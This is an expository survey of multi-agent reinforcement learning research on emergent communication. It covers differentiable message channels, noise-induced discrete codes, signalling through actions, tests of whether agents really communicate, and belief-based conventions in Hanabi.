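The reward is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 can win every time if the message reveals s₁. But as with parity in the hats riddle, the message helps only if the receiver combines it correctly with its own observation.

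Before the agents have a code, agent 1's messages are unrelated to s₁ and agent 2 ignores them. Each of agent 2's actions then earns 1 half the time and −1 half the time, and so does each of agent 1's messages. Agent 1's Q-value for each message and the average reward that follows it are therefore both 0. The expected learning signal is the difference between them, so it is also 0 for every message. The estimates still change after single plays, but they are equally likely to go up or down.

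DIAL uses the same rewards but multiplies each one by a sensitivity before averaging. The sensitivity is the amount by which the receiver's Q-value for its chosen action would rise if the message rose slightly. The average push on the message is

average of (r − Q(s₂, m, a)) × ∂Q/∂m.

An untrained network has random weights, so its sensitivity varies between situations. The table gives an example with invented sensitivities and Q-values close to zero.

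| s₂ | a | Sensitivity | Reward if s₁ = 0 | Push if s₁ = 0 | Reward if s₁ = 1 | Push if s₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Although the rewards cancel, the pushes do not, so the sender learns to send a higher number when it sees 0 and a lower one when it sees 1. Its messages then carry information about s₁ that the receiver can learn from. With different starting weights, the sender could have learned the reverse.

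This escape works only if the receiver's network can respond to combinations of the message and what agent 2 sees. In a network that only adds up its weighted inputs, a change in the message shifts each action's Q-value by an amount that doesn't depend on what agent 2 saw, so the four pushes would cancel too.

Two games with pictures of handwritten digits support this. In one, each of two agents sees a red or green digit, sends one bit and picks one of two actions. The reward has the same parity-like structure, and agents can earn more by sending whether the digit is odd or even than by sending its colour. RIAL's score fluctuated as the team got stuck around inferior codes, while DIAL did far better. In the other game, the agents exchange four one-bit messages and then guess each other's digit, with no reward until the end. RIAL failed to learn this game. DIAL with shared weights learned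 a binary code for the ten digits, which the researchers could read by listing the bits sent for each digit.

### Three prisoners, then four

With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without shared weights. DIAL with shared weights was the fastest, and it learned the same code as DDRQN, in which the light shows whether one or two prisoners have visited.

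Separate Q-learners had learned almost nothing in the first paper's three-prisoner test, so the reserved channel may have helped them here. But Foerster and colleagues had also stopped discounting later rewards and changed how they updated the lagging copy of the network. It is therefore unclear from the comparison which of these changes made the difference.

With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights did best. DIAL with separate weights performed about as well as RIAL with shared weights, which suggests that the gradient can partly make up for not sharing weights.

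Even when DIAL's agents have separate weights, they do not learn independently, because each agent's errors directly adjust the others' messages during training. Only RIAL with separate networks resembles strangers having to settle on a code from results alone. This combination could not beat a team with no communication, even though the designers had given the agents a channel for their messages.

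### Noise and two-valued messages

DIAL agents send real numbers during training but bits during play, so their code must still work after a threshold turns each number into 0 or 1. Without noise, a sender could give different meanings to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which the threshold would all turn into 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 blurs such small differences. If the message m is 0, the receiver may get almost any value between 0 and 1. If m is 6, the receiver gets a value above 0.88 about 98 per cent of the time. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the noise changes large positive and negative messages least.

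In the switch riddle, Foerster and colleagues found that messages trained without noise gathered around the centre, while those trained with noise split into two groups. They suggest that this helps explain why human language uses discrete units.

Information theory offers some support. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019), in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, study a channel that adds Gaussian noise to a sender's signal, which can be any number within a fixed range. A classic result is that the sender conveys the most information by using only finitely many of these values. If the range extends no more than about 1.67 standard deviations of the noise on either side of zero, the best choice is the two end points. Between about 1.67 and 2.79, it is the two end points and zero. A code can therefore become discrete just because the channel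 is noisy and its range is limited.

This does not fully explain why DIAL's messages took two values. Foerster and colleagues roughly estimate that the logistic function leaves a usable range about 10 wide. When σ is 2, that range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its center, and three values would carry slightly more information than two. Under their stricter criterion, the receiver must be able to tell the values apart reliably, so only two values are possible once σ exceeds 2.

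Whether agents pack extra information into their messages also depends on the task. Three prisoners need the light to distinguish only two counts, so a third value would not help. In the digit-guessing game, a single bit cannot distinguish ten digits, and agents trained with weak noise (σ = 0.5) packed extra information into their real-valued messages. Their score dropped to about 70 per cent of its training level when the threshold reduced each message to one bit. With four bits available and the same noise, the score did not drop.

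Agents can also learn a binary code without noise. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning*, compared DIAL's method with several others, including the straight-through estimator, which uses no noise. It sends hard bits from the start of training and computes gradients as if the threshold had let the number through unchanged. In a task where five agents had to work out whether they had all received the same number out of 256, it came close to the maximum score after 5,000 training iterations. The noisy methods began to improve only after about 15,000, because their messages first had to grow large enough to stand out from the noise.

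DIAL's noise helped when the channel itself made mistakes. Vanneste and colleagues gave each message a 50 per cent chance of having one bit flipped. The agents had only two numbers to tell apart, but needed three bits to do so reliably. Agents trained with the straight-through estimator ended up sending the same message for both numbers, while those trained with DIAL's noise found messages that stayed distinct after any single flip, as 000 and 111 do.

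Noise can thus turn a continuous code into a two-valued one when the task needs only two values. This is weak evidence about human language, because the researchers chose the noise to prepare the messages for a threshold they already planned to apply. In the first version of the riddle, the code is two-valued from the start because a light switch has only two positions.

### Where the gradient stops

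DIAL can pass gradients from receiver to sender because the program computes everything between them. The noise and the logistic function are known formulas, so the program can calculate how a small change in m would alter the receiver's input. This doesn't work for an agent that signals by action, because it picks "On" from a list of options with no values in between. As Vanneste and colleagues explain, a hard threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so no useful gradient can pass through it.

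The straight-through estimator gets around the threshold, but the environment still lies between the action and the partner who sees its effects. Agents usually do not know how the environment changes, and can only try an action and observe the result. Replacing the action with an adjustable number during training would not help either, because the action also does something in the task, and a player cannot play 40 per cent of a card. DIAL assumes that a channel already exists. Researchers later found ways to build one out of ordinary actions.

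*Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* uses a version of the riddle in which turning the light on or off is an ordinary action again and no gradients pass between the prisoners. Independent Q-learning needed roughly 200,000 samples from the riddle itself to find the best policy for three prisoners. The paper's own method needed 10,000, because it used them to learn a simulator of the riddle and then trained the prisoners in the simulator. The prisoners still had to find their code by trial and error there.

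Both versions of the riddle remain in use under the same name. *Mava* (Pretorius, Tessera and colleagues, 2021), a software library for training teams of agents, models the switch as messages and uses the game to test its communication module. *JaxMARL* traces the riddle to DIAL but makes toggling the light one of the prisoner's three choices. A high score on the riddle may therefore mean either that the agents learned to use a channel they were given or that they learned to signal through an action.

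The task is no longer much of a challenge. *JaxMARL* includes it for debugging but doesn't recommend it for comparing algorithms. The library simulates 67 million steps of the riddle per second when 10,000 copies run at once and the prisoners act at random.

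## 2017 to 2019: movements as signals, and tests of whether agents communicate

When the light switch became a message channel, a prisoner's bit served only to inform, whereas a task action always has some other effect. A partner may therefore learn from an action even when it was never meant to tell them anything. For example, a person who takes an umbrella from the stand lets everyone in the hall know that it is raining, but would take it even if the hall were empty.

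Biologists call this kind of behaviour a cue, meaning that observers can learn from it but it does not occur because of their reaction. A signal does occur because of how observers react, and they react that way because it is informative. For agents that learn from reward, an action is a signal if training strengthened it because of how partners respond, and a cue if the agent would have learned it anyway. By this standard, the three prisoners' use of the light is a signal, since flipping the switch earns no reward unless a later visitor acts on it.

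Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, in *How do communication systems emerge?*, point out that this mutual dependence creates a chicken-and-egg problem. Studies of animals suggest two solutions. In ritualization, observers start responding to a cue, and the behaviour then changes to take advantage of their response. In sensory manipulation, a signal triggers a response that observers already have for another reason. Some male water mites, for example, court females by shaking their legs, which triggers the response to vibrations that females use to find prey.

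### Robots that could only move

Both routes start from behaviour that has some other use. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001), Quinn objected that earlier simulations had ruled out both routes by giving agents a ready-made channel. Quinn simulated pairs of small round robots with two wheels and eight infra-red sensors, which detect objects up to about 5 cm away. The two robots start within range of each other and have ten seconds to move at least 25 cm without colliding or moving out of sensor range. This seems to require a leader and a follower, but the design doesn't assign these roles, and neither robot can sense which way the other is facing.

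An evolutionary algorithm, rather than learning from experience, produced these robots' neural networks. It ran for 2,000 generations with a population of 180. In 27 of 30 runs, the robots came to score consistently above 0.975 out of 1.

Quinn examined one run in detail. Both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. The first to face its partner moves up close and rocks back and forth. If the second robot senses the first close by while it is still turning, it reverses away once it has lined up, and the first robot follows. If a robot lines up without having sensed its partner close by, it moves in and rocks instead. Quinn traced this behaviour through the evolved network and found that a robot reverses when the sensor beside its left wheel gives a maximum reading for three time steps in a row. If a front sensor gives a reading without that sequence, the robot goes forward.

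The early generations show how the response could come before the signal. At first the robots drove straight ahead. Between generations 50 and 100 they evolved ways of avoiding collisions, and pairs that met head-on got stuck, edging towards each other and back. Around generation 110, some robots began to back away after being close to their partners for a long time, and the partners, no longer blocked, drove forward after them. Neither movement was a signal yet, but once closeness could make a partner reverse, robots that came close at the right moment scored better, and evolution gradually shaped the approach into a signal.

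In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated the experiment with different sensors and with if-then rules instead of neural networks. The most common and most successful strategy was similar to Quinn's. They still doubted that it was communication, because the approach did not become more exaggerated over time, as it should in ritualization. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they distinguish behaviour that evolved on both sides because it conveys information from behaviour that merely relies on a partner's regular habits. When they added sensor noise and internal memory to encourage a clearer signal, the results were inconclusive. Their doubt is reasonable, because a robot has to be near its partner to follow it, so the approach would be of some use even if it conveyed no information.

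### People who could only move

*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) put people in a similar position. In its embodied communication game, two players at separate computers each move a stick figure around a box with four quadrants. Each quadrant is randomly coloured red, blue, green or yellow, and the two boxes always share at least one colour. Players see both figures move but only the colours of their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour, and a pair's final score is its longest run of consecutive points. The figures move only between the centres of quadrants, so players can't trace letters.

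The players have to invent a code and also get each other to notice that some of their movements are signals. Of 12 pairs who played for 40 minutes, seven reported some success. Their longest runs were 83, 66, 54, 49, 39, 17 and 14 points, while none of the other five pairs got beyond 7.

Five of the seven pairs built their codes in much the same way. They first settled on a default colour, say red, and moved to it whenever they could. This involves no signal and often fails, because both boxes contain red in only about half of all rounds. Eventually a player with no red did something pointless, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box. Players said afterwards that they had meant something like "No red!" The partner could tell that the movement was deliberate, but not which colour to choose instead. Once the pair had settled on, say, blue when red was unavailable, the movement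 came to mean "blue", and movements for the other two colours followed easily.

The odd movement stood out because each player expected a partner with a red quadrant to go straight to it. The Psychologist reports that in further experiments, players who had no such expectations of each other often failed. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) argues that humans, and probably only humans, can make it clear that they are trying to communicate. Reinforcement learning agents don't need this ability. They can learn to respond to a movement without recognising it as a signal, as long as responding brings more reward.

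### Pointing, leading and pushing

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, found that agents learned to gesture when they could not exchange symbols. The agents move around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks, and can direct their gaze at any point. Each has a private goal, such as getting a particular partner to a particular landmark. All the agents use the same policy and share one reward. In the main experiments, they exchange symbols and cannot see each other. Mordatch and Abbeel then disabled the symbols and varied what the partner could see.

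| What the partner can see | What the agent with the goal does |
|---|---|
| The agent's position and gaze | Looks at the landmark, and the partner goes there |
| The agent's position only | Heads for the landmark itself, to guide the partner there |
| Neither | Pushes the partner to the landmark |

Looking and leading are signals by the standard above, because the agent earned nothing directly from either and could benefit only through its partner's response. Pushing is not a signal, since it works even if the partner learns nothing from it. An outsider could also read looking and leading more easily than a parity code, because the agent looks at or heads for the place it means.

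However, the training conditions were unusually favourable. Mordatch and Abbeel wrote the physics of their world as differentiable formulas, so gradients could pass from the partner's movements back through the environment to the agent's gaze. DIAL had passed gradients between agents only through messages. Mordatch and Abbeel give examples of the gestures but no scores, so it is unclear how reliably the gestures emerged.

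### A reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without such gradients and gave agents an extra reward for influencing each other. Their agents collect apples in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Each has its own network and its own reward, and can gain at the group's expense, so the games are not purely cooperative. At each step, agent k receives

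rₖ = αeₖ + βcₖ,

where eₖ is its reward from the game, cₖ is its influence, and α and β are weights. Its influence on a single partner, j, is

cₖ = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) log [p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)],

summed over the actions aⱼ that j could take. The term p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) is the probability that j takes action aⱼ in situation sⱼ, given what k has just done. To get p(aⱼ | sⱼ), the program works out what j would do after each of the actions open to k, and averages the results according to how likely k was to take each one. The formula, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far k's actual choice shifted j away from this average. With several partners, the program adds up k's influence on each.

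Suppose k is equally likely to move or stand still. Its partner heads north 90 per cent of the time if k moves and 10 per cent of the time if k stands still, which averages out at half the time. When k moves, and north and not-north are the only options, its influence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

If the partner heads north equally often in both cases, k's influence is zero.

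In both games, groups that included agents with this reward collected more in total than groups whose members could see one another's actions but had no reward for influence. In one game of Cleanup, the influencing agent moved only to go after an apple, while the others wandered around waiting for apples to appear. A partner that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and changed its plans. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for the presence or absence of apples, and compare it to the waggle dance of honeybees.

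Moving toward an apple is only a cue, since any agent that collects apples would do it. The movement became informative because the agent otherwise stood still, which the influence reward gave it an incentive to do. This is a good reason to call the pattern a signal. But Jaques and colleagues found it by inspecting the play of high-scoring groups, and they do not say how common it was, though they saw a similar effect in Harvest.

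An agent can also earn this reward without helping anyone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits either agent. For instance, an agent could change its partners' plans by getting in their way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this risk for actions but consider messages safer, because a listener that trains only on the game's reward can ignore messages that don't help. In their message experiments, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

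### Signals that nobody uses

A working code needs an informative sender and a responsive receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call these two properties positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour. They found that most of the measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

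Suppose that, in a hats riddle with two prisoners in line, the rear prisoner always names the colour of the front prisoner's hat, and the front prisoner always says "red".

| Front hat | Rear answer | Front answer | Front answer after a change to the rear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | "red" | "red" | "red" |
| blue | "blue" | "red" | "red" |

The rear prisoner's answers always match the front hat, but the front prisoner ignores them, so the pair does no better than guessing. A researcher who compared only the columns for the rear prisoner's answers and the front hat would think the pair had a perfect code. The last column shows that the front prisoner's answer stays the same when the researcher changes what the front prisoner hears and leaves the hats alone.

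Lowe and colleagues found the same thing in trained agents. In each round, two agents with partly overlapping interests saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans. But changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 per cent of games with the smallest table, and in nearly all games with the largest. The messages agents sent predicted their actions just as well when, throughout training, the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it.

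The pattern arose because each agent used the same inner layers to choose its action and its message. To choose actions well, those layers had to distinguish between situations that called for different actions. The messages reflected these differences as a side effect, even when the researchers left the message output untrained. The relationship almost disappeared when each agent had separate networks for actions and messages. In any case, the receiver had little reason to use the messages, because it could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

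Comparing messages with the receiver's actions can also mislead. If two agents both see a lamp turn green, one may say "green" while the other turns left, even if the second agent hears nothing. With parity codes, the comparison misses real communication. In a line of three or more prisoners, the second prisoner always depends on the first one's answer, but their answers are uncorrelated because the right response to "blue" changes with the hats in view. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the receiver's situation fixed, changing only the message, and measuring how much the receiver's action probabilities shift. This measure, which they call the causal influence of communication, is closely related to the influence that Jaques and colleagues used as a reward.

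Shutting off the channel in a trained team is a less reliable test. The score may fall even if the messages carried no information, because neural networks often perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Lowe and colleagues prefer to train separate teams with and without the channel, as Foerster and colleagues did when they disabled the light switch. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that even then, the channel may have helped simply by adding capacity to the network.

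*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". An agent meets it if one message changes its behaviour, even for the worse.

These tests are harder to apply to signalling by action. Changing a player's move also changes the game, so a partner may be reacting to the new situation instead of to any information in the move. Jaques and colleagues could separate these two effects because their agents received each other's actions as an extra input, which the program could change without changing the rest of the scene.

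### Training agents to signal and to listen

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) used the two properties to aid training. Its agents had separate networks and learned to use a message channel from reward alone, the arrangement that had worked worst in the switch riddle. Such agents can get stuck, with the speaker sending random messages and the listener ignoring them. To help prevent this, Eccles and colleagues added a term to each agent's training objective.

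The speaker's term encourages a high value of

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x),

the mutual information between its message, m, and everything it has experienced so far, x. H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(m) is high when the speaker uses all its messages about equally often. H(m | x) is low when someone who knew the speaker's experience could predict the message. (Training towards the lowest possible H(m | x) worked badly, so they aimed for a moderate value.) The listener's term encourages a high value of

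Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

summed over its possible actions a. Here x is the listener's own experience, including messages, and x′ is the same experience without them. The first probability comes from the listener's actual policy and the second from an estimate of what it would do on average if it didn't know the messages.

Neither term determines what a message will mean, and most policies that score well on them are useless for the task. The terms only help start one side of the communication, either speaking or listening, so that the other side has something to learn from. Eccles and colleagues tested them on two tasks, with 50 runs for each setting. In the first, the speaker and the listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener must give the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure in a set of tunnels but can never reach it, and the other can reach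 it but must search a long time to find it.

| Addition to training | Runs with a useful code, digit sums | Runs with a useful code, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Term for listening | 88% | 64% |
| Term for signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both terms | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done. No run found a useful code for the digit sums, and the reward brought no significant gain in Treasure Hunt. They explain that, for a given listener, the most influential way of choosing messages does not depend on what the speaker has seen. The apple code may have avoided this problem because the influencing agent was also collecting apples, which tied its movements to where the apples were.

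In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, when one of the five symbols was sent, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 per cent of the time. To test whether the collecting agent used this symbol, Eccles and colleagues let the game run for 100 steps and then replaced every message with it. The collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they did not replace the messages.

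The training term that encourages signalling would be awkward to use when agents can communicate only through their task actions, because an agent that varied its moves to make them informative would often have to make worse moves.

### Codes that work but do not resemble language

People may be unable to read a code even when agents have been shown to use it. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents on a game of questions and answers. The answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner must name two of the object's attributes, such as its colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. The agents exchange symbols over two rounds. They reached near-perfect scores in training under every condition, but their codes depended heavily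 on the limits the researchers set.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified each object by its own pair of symbols. The agents therefore had no agreed code for new objects and succeeded on only 25.6 per cent of them. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and 12 for answers. That was enough for one word per attribute and one per value, but the answerer's second symbol meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol stood for different things depending on the question.

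A readable code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. Each question symbol then stood for one attribute, and the answers kept their meanings, so "1" in reply to a question about colour always meant blue. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents also developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, but their training included a penalty that discouraged large vocabularies. In both cases, the researchers' restrictions were a large part of why the code resembled language.

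### Coordination without a shared reading

Agents that communicate successfully may still interpret their code differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of simple learning agents that swap the roles of sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green state and sends a signal. The receiver, in a separate environment, then opens or closes a switch. Both receive a reward of 1 if the action was right for the colour and −1 if it was wrong. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the colour, and nobody tells them which action goes with which colour.

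After 10,000 rounds, the pairs were earning full reward. In about 40 per cent of the 1,000 repetitions, both agents used the signals in the same way, and in another 40 per cent they used them in exactly opposite ways. Suppose that the correct action is to open the switch for red and close it for green, and that Ann and Ben have learned the following habits.

| Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving "ba" | On receiving "du" |
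|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | "ba" | "du" | closes | opens |
| Ben | "du" | "ba" | opens | closes |

When Ann sees red, she sends "ba", and Ben correctly opens the switch. When Ben sees red, he sends "du", and Ann correctly opens it. They also succeed when either of them sees green. But Ann would close the switch if she received "ba". If she assumed that Ben read it as she does, she would wrongly conclude that the switch should be closed on red. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding. It would pass both of Lowe and colleagues' tests, since the signals depend on the colour and changing a signal changes the receiver's action.

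When a third agent joined the pairs, the average reward dropped to 0.62 and had recovered only to 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Pairs with a shared reading adapted to the newcomer, while those with opposite readings generally did not.

Three agents that all played with one another from the start almost always came to read signals the same way. If a third agent, Cal, has to respond correctly to both Ann and Ben, and can read each signal in only one way, then Ann and Ben must send the same signal for the same colour. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so all three must use the same signals and interpret them the same way. Agents that succeed while all following the same rule for sending, as the three prisoners did with their light switch, cannot misunderstand one another in this way.

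The safeguard fails if two of the three agents never play together. Kondylidis and colleagues kept two agents apart for the first 10,000 rounds, and the teams still earned almost full reward, although only half of the receiver's actions were what the sender would have done. When the two could play together, the average reward fell to about 0.7 and stayed there.

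## 2018 to 2020: agents infer private information from actions in Hanabi and bridge

Ann and Ben had learned which response earned a reward, but not how to infer from a signal which colour the other had seen. From 2018, several groups trained agents to make such inferences by estimating what a partner must have observed to choose an action. They tested the agents mainly on card games, in which every signal also uses up something the team needs.

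### What a hint in Hanabi tells a partner

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because players do well only if they reason about why their partners act as they do.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

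- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card and recovers a token for the team.
- **Play.** The player tries to add a card to a stack. If it is not the next card in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. A team that loses all three lives scores 0 under the official rules, although some researchers let it keep its points.

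The tokens allow at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content, which is what it would reveal under the rules even if the player giving it had chosen it at random.

In an example adapted from Bard and colleagues, Ben holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. The red stack is empty, but the team has already played a yellow 1. If Ann says "1", she points out both cards and Ben can't tell which to play. Instead she says "red", which picks out only the red 1. Ben learns directly only that this card is red and his others are not. But Ann had little reason to spend a token on a red card he couldn't play, and the only playable red card is the 1, so his card is probably the red 1. Because she named the colour and not the rank, he may also guess that another of his cards is a 1 he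 should not play.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack needs a 2, and Cal, who plays after Ben, holds a red 2. Ann tells Cal that he has a 2. Cal will probably assume it is white and play it, which would lose the team a life. Ben can see that Cal's card is red. The hint makes sense to him only if he holds the red 1 himself and Ann expects him to play it first, so he plays his newest card. Ann has used one hint token to get two cards played, and has told Ben about his own hand through a hint to Cal.

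### Exploration makes actions harder to interpret

This kind of inference assumes that the partner acted for a reason. But agents in training often act at random to find out what works, and an agent that reads meaning into its partner's random action learns something false.

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much damage this does. If an agent with private information f explores at rate ε and has |U| actions to choose from, the probability that it takes action u is

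P(u | f) = (1 − ε) · 1[u = u*(f)] + ε/|U|.

Here u*(f) is the action the agent rates highest for f, called the greedy action, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first part of the formula lets an observer rule out every f that would have led the agent to do something else. The second part is the same for every f, so it puts some probability back on all of them, and when ε is 1 the observer learns nothing from the action.

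Random exploration most affects the signals that agents use rarely. In two-player Hanabi, an agent has up to 20 actions: five plays, five discards and ten hints. Suppose it reserves one hint for a situation that comes up 2 per cent of the time. Without exploration, a partner who gets this hint can be certain of the situation. If ε is 0.1, the partner can be only 79 per cent sure, because about one in five of these hints is accidental. If ε is 0.3, about half are accidental. A partner who loses lives by trusting the hint will learn to ignore it.

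Bard and colleagues turned off exploration after the first 1,000 training steps for one of their agents, which left it little chance to discover better codes. They also point out that trying out one action at a time is a poor way to test a code, because what a hint conveys depends on all the situations in which the sender would give it. An agent that changes its behaviour in just one situation has not really tried a different code.

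### A belief that every player can compute

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (BAD), found a way for agents to explore without confusing their partners. The agents try out whole rules for choosing actions, and the method ensures that every player knows which rule is in use.

It first has to avoid an endless regress. What Ben should infer from Ann's hint depends on what Ann believed about Ben's beliefs, which included his beliefs about hers, and so on. BAD replaces all this with a public belief, a probability distribution over everyone's private information that takes into account only what all players have observed. Each player can compute it alone, and they all get the same answer. Each turn then has three steps:

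1. An imaginary coordinator, who sees only public information, picks a rule that assigns an action to everything the acting player might privately observe. In two-player Hanabi, this means an action for each hand the partner might hold.
2. The acting player looks up what it actually observes and takes the action assigned to it.
3. Everyone rules out the possibilities for which the rule assigns a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

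If ρ is the rule and u the action, the last step is

P(f | u) = 1[ρ(f) = u] P(f) / Σ 1[ρ(f′) = u] P(f′),

where P(f) is the public belief before the action and the sum covers every possibility f′.

During training, the coordinator picks rules partly at random. The players start their random number generators from the same number, so they all draw the same rule. Because they know which rule was drawn, they can learn as much from a partner's experimental action as from any other. In *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) trace the approach to work on control theory by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) and describe each player as carrying an identical copy of the coordinator. The players can therefore agree on a new rule before every move without communicating.

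### The update in a game with two cards

Foerster and colleagues first tried the method on a small game. Two players each get a card, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and neither sees the other's. Player 1 chooses A, B or C. Player 2 sees this choice and then picks a, b or c. The table gives the team's reward for a, b and c in that order.

| Player 1's card and action | Player 2 has card 1 | Player 2 has card 2 |
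|---|---|---|
| Card 1, A | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Card 1, B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Card 1, C | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Card 2, A | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Card 2, B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Card 2, C | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |

If player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses b, the team always gets 8. To get 10, player 2 has to choose a when the cards match and c when they differ, and so needs to know player 1's card.

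Suppose the public rule is "C with card 1, A with card 2", and player 1 chooses C. Before the move, each card has probability ½. Under the rule, player 1 chooses C with probability 1 if it has card 1 and 0 if it has card 2, which gives 1 × ½ = ½ for card 1 and 0 × ½ = 0 for card 2. Dividing by the total, ½, gives card 1 a probability of 1. If player 2 has card 2, it now knows that the cards differ, chooses c and earns 10. With ordinary exploration at ε = 0.3, the values would be 0.8 × ½ and 0.1 × ½, so player 2 could be only 89 per cent sure that player 1 has card 1.

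The rule determines what the action conveys. Player 1 has nine possible rules, and the next table shows the results for five of them, assuming that player 2 responds as well as possible.

| Rule for player 1 | Probability of card 1 after the action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| C with card 1, A with card 2 | 1 after C, 0 after A | 10 |
| B with card 1, A with card 2 | 1 after B, 0 after A | 9 |
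| B with either card | ½ after B | 8 |
| A with card 1, C with card 2 | 1 after A, 0 after C | 7.5 |
| A with either card | ½ after A | 5 |

The fourth rule reverses the first and reveals just as much, but it earns less because C is a bad move with card 2. The two parity codes in the hats riddle worked equally well, but here the actions also affect the reward in other ways, so one code is best.

BAD beat a standard learning method on this game but did not fully solve it. Hu and Foerster put its average at about 9.5, no better than independent Q-learning with a table. BAD would get that average if about half its runs found the best rule and the others stopped at a rule worth 9. Sokota and colleagues tested Q-learning on exact public beliefs in six games of this size, including this one, and it solved them all. They attribute BAD's failure to the approximations that let it handle much larger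 games.

### BAD's hints in Hanabi

Two-player Hanabi is much larger, with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept a separate probability distribution for each card, as if the cards were nearly independent, and estimated each update from thousands of randomly sampled hands.

BAD averaged 24.17 points when teams that lost all their lives kept their score, and it got a perfect 25 in 58.6 per cent of games. FireFlower, a program with handwritten conventions, had averaged 23.37. Recurrent networks that received the same literal information about the cards, but had to learn for themselves what a partner's choices implied, reached 23.92. Players who cheat by looking at their own cards average only about 24.9, so BAD closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the recurrent networks and cheating players. Under the official rules, BAD scored 23.92,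 the best result then known for two players.

Foerster and colleagues identified some of the program's conventions from records of games. The partner responded to a "red" or "yellow" hint by playing its newest card more than 80 per cent of the time. This is useful because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. The partner responded to a "white" or "blue" hint by discarding its newest card more than 25 per cent of the time. All the best agents they studied used two colours to mean "play your newest card". The program also sometimes tried to play a card that didn't fit, apparently accepting the loss of a life to inform its partner.

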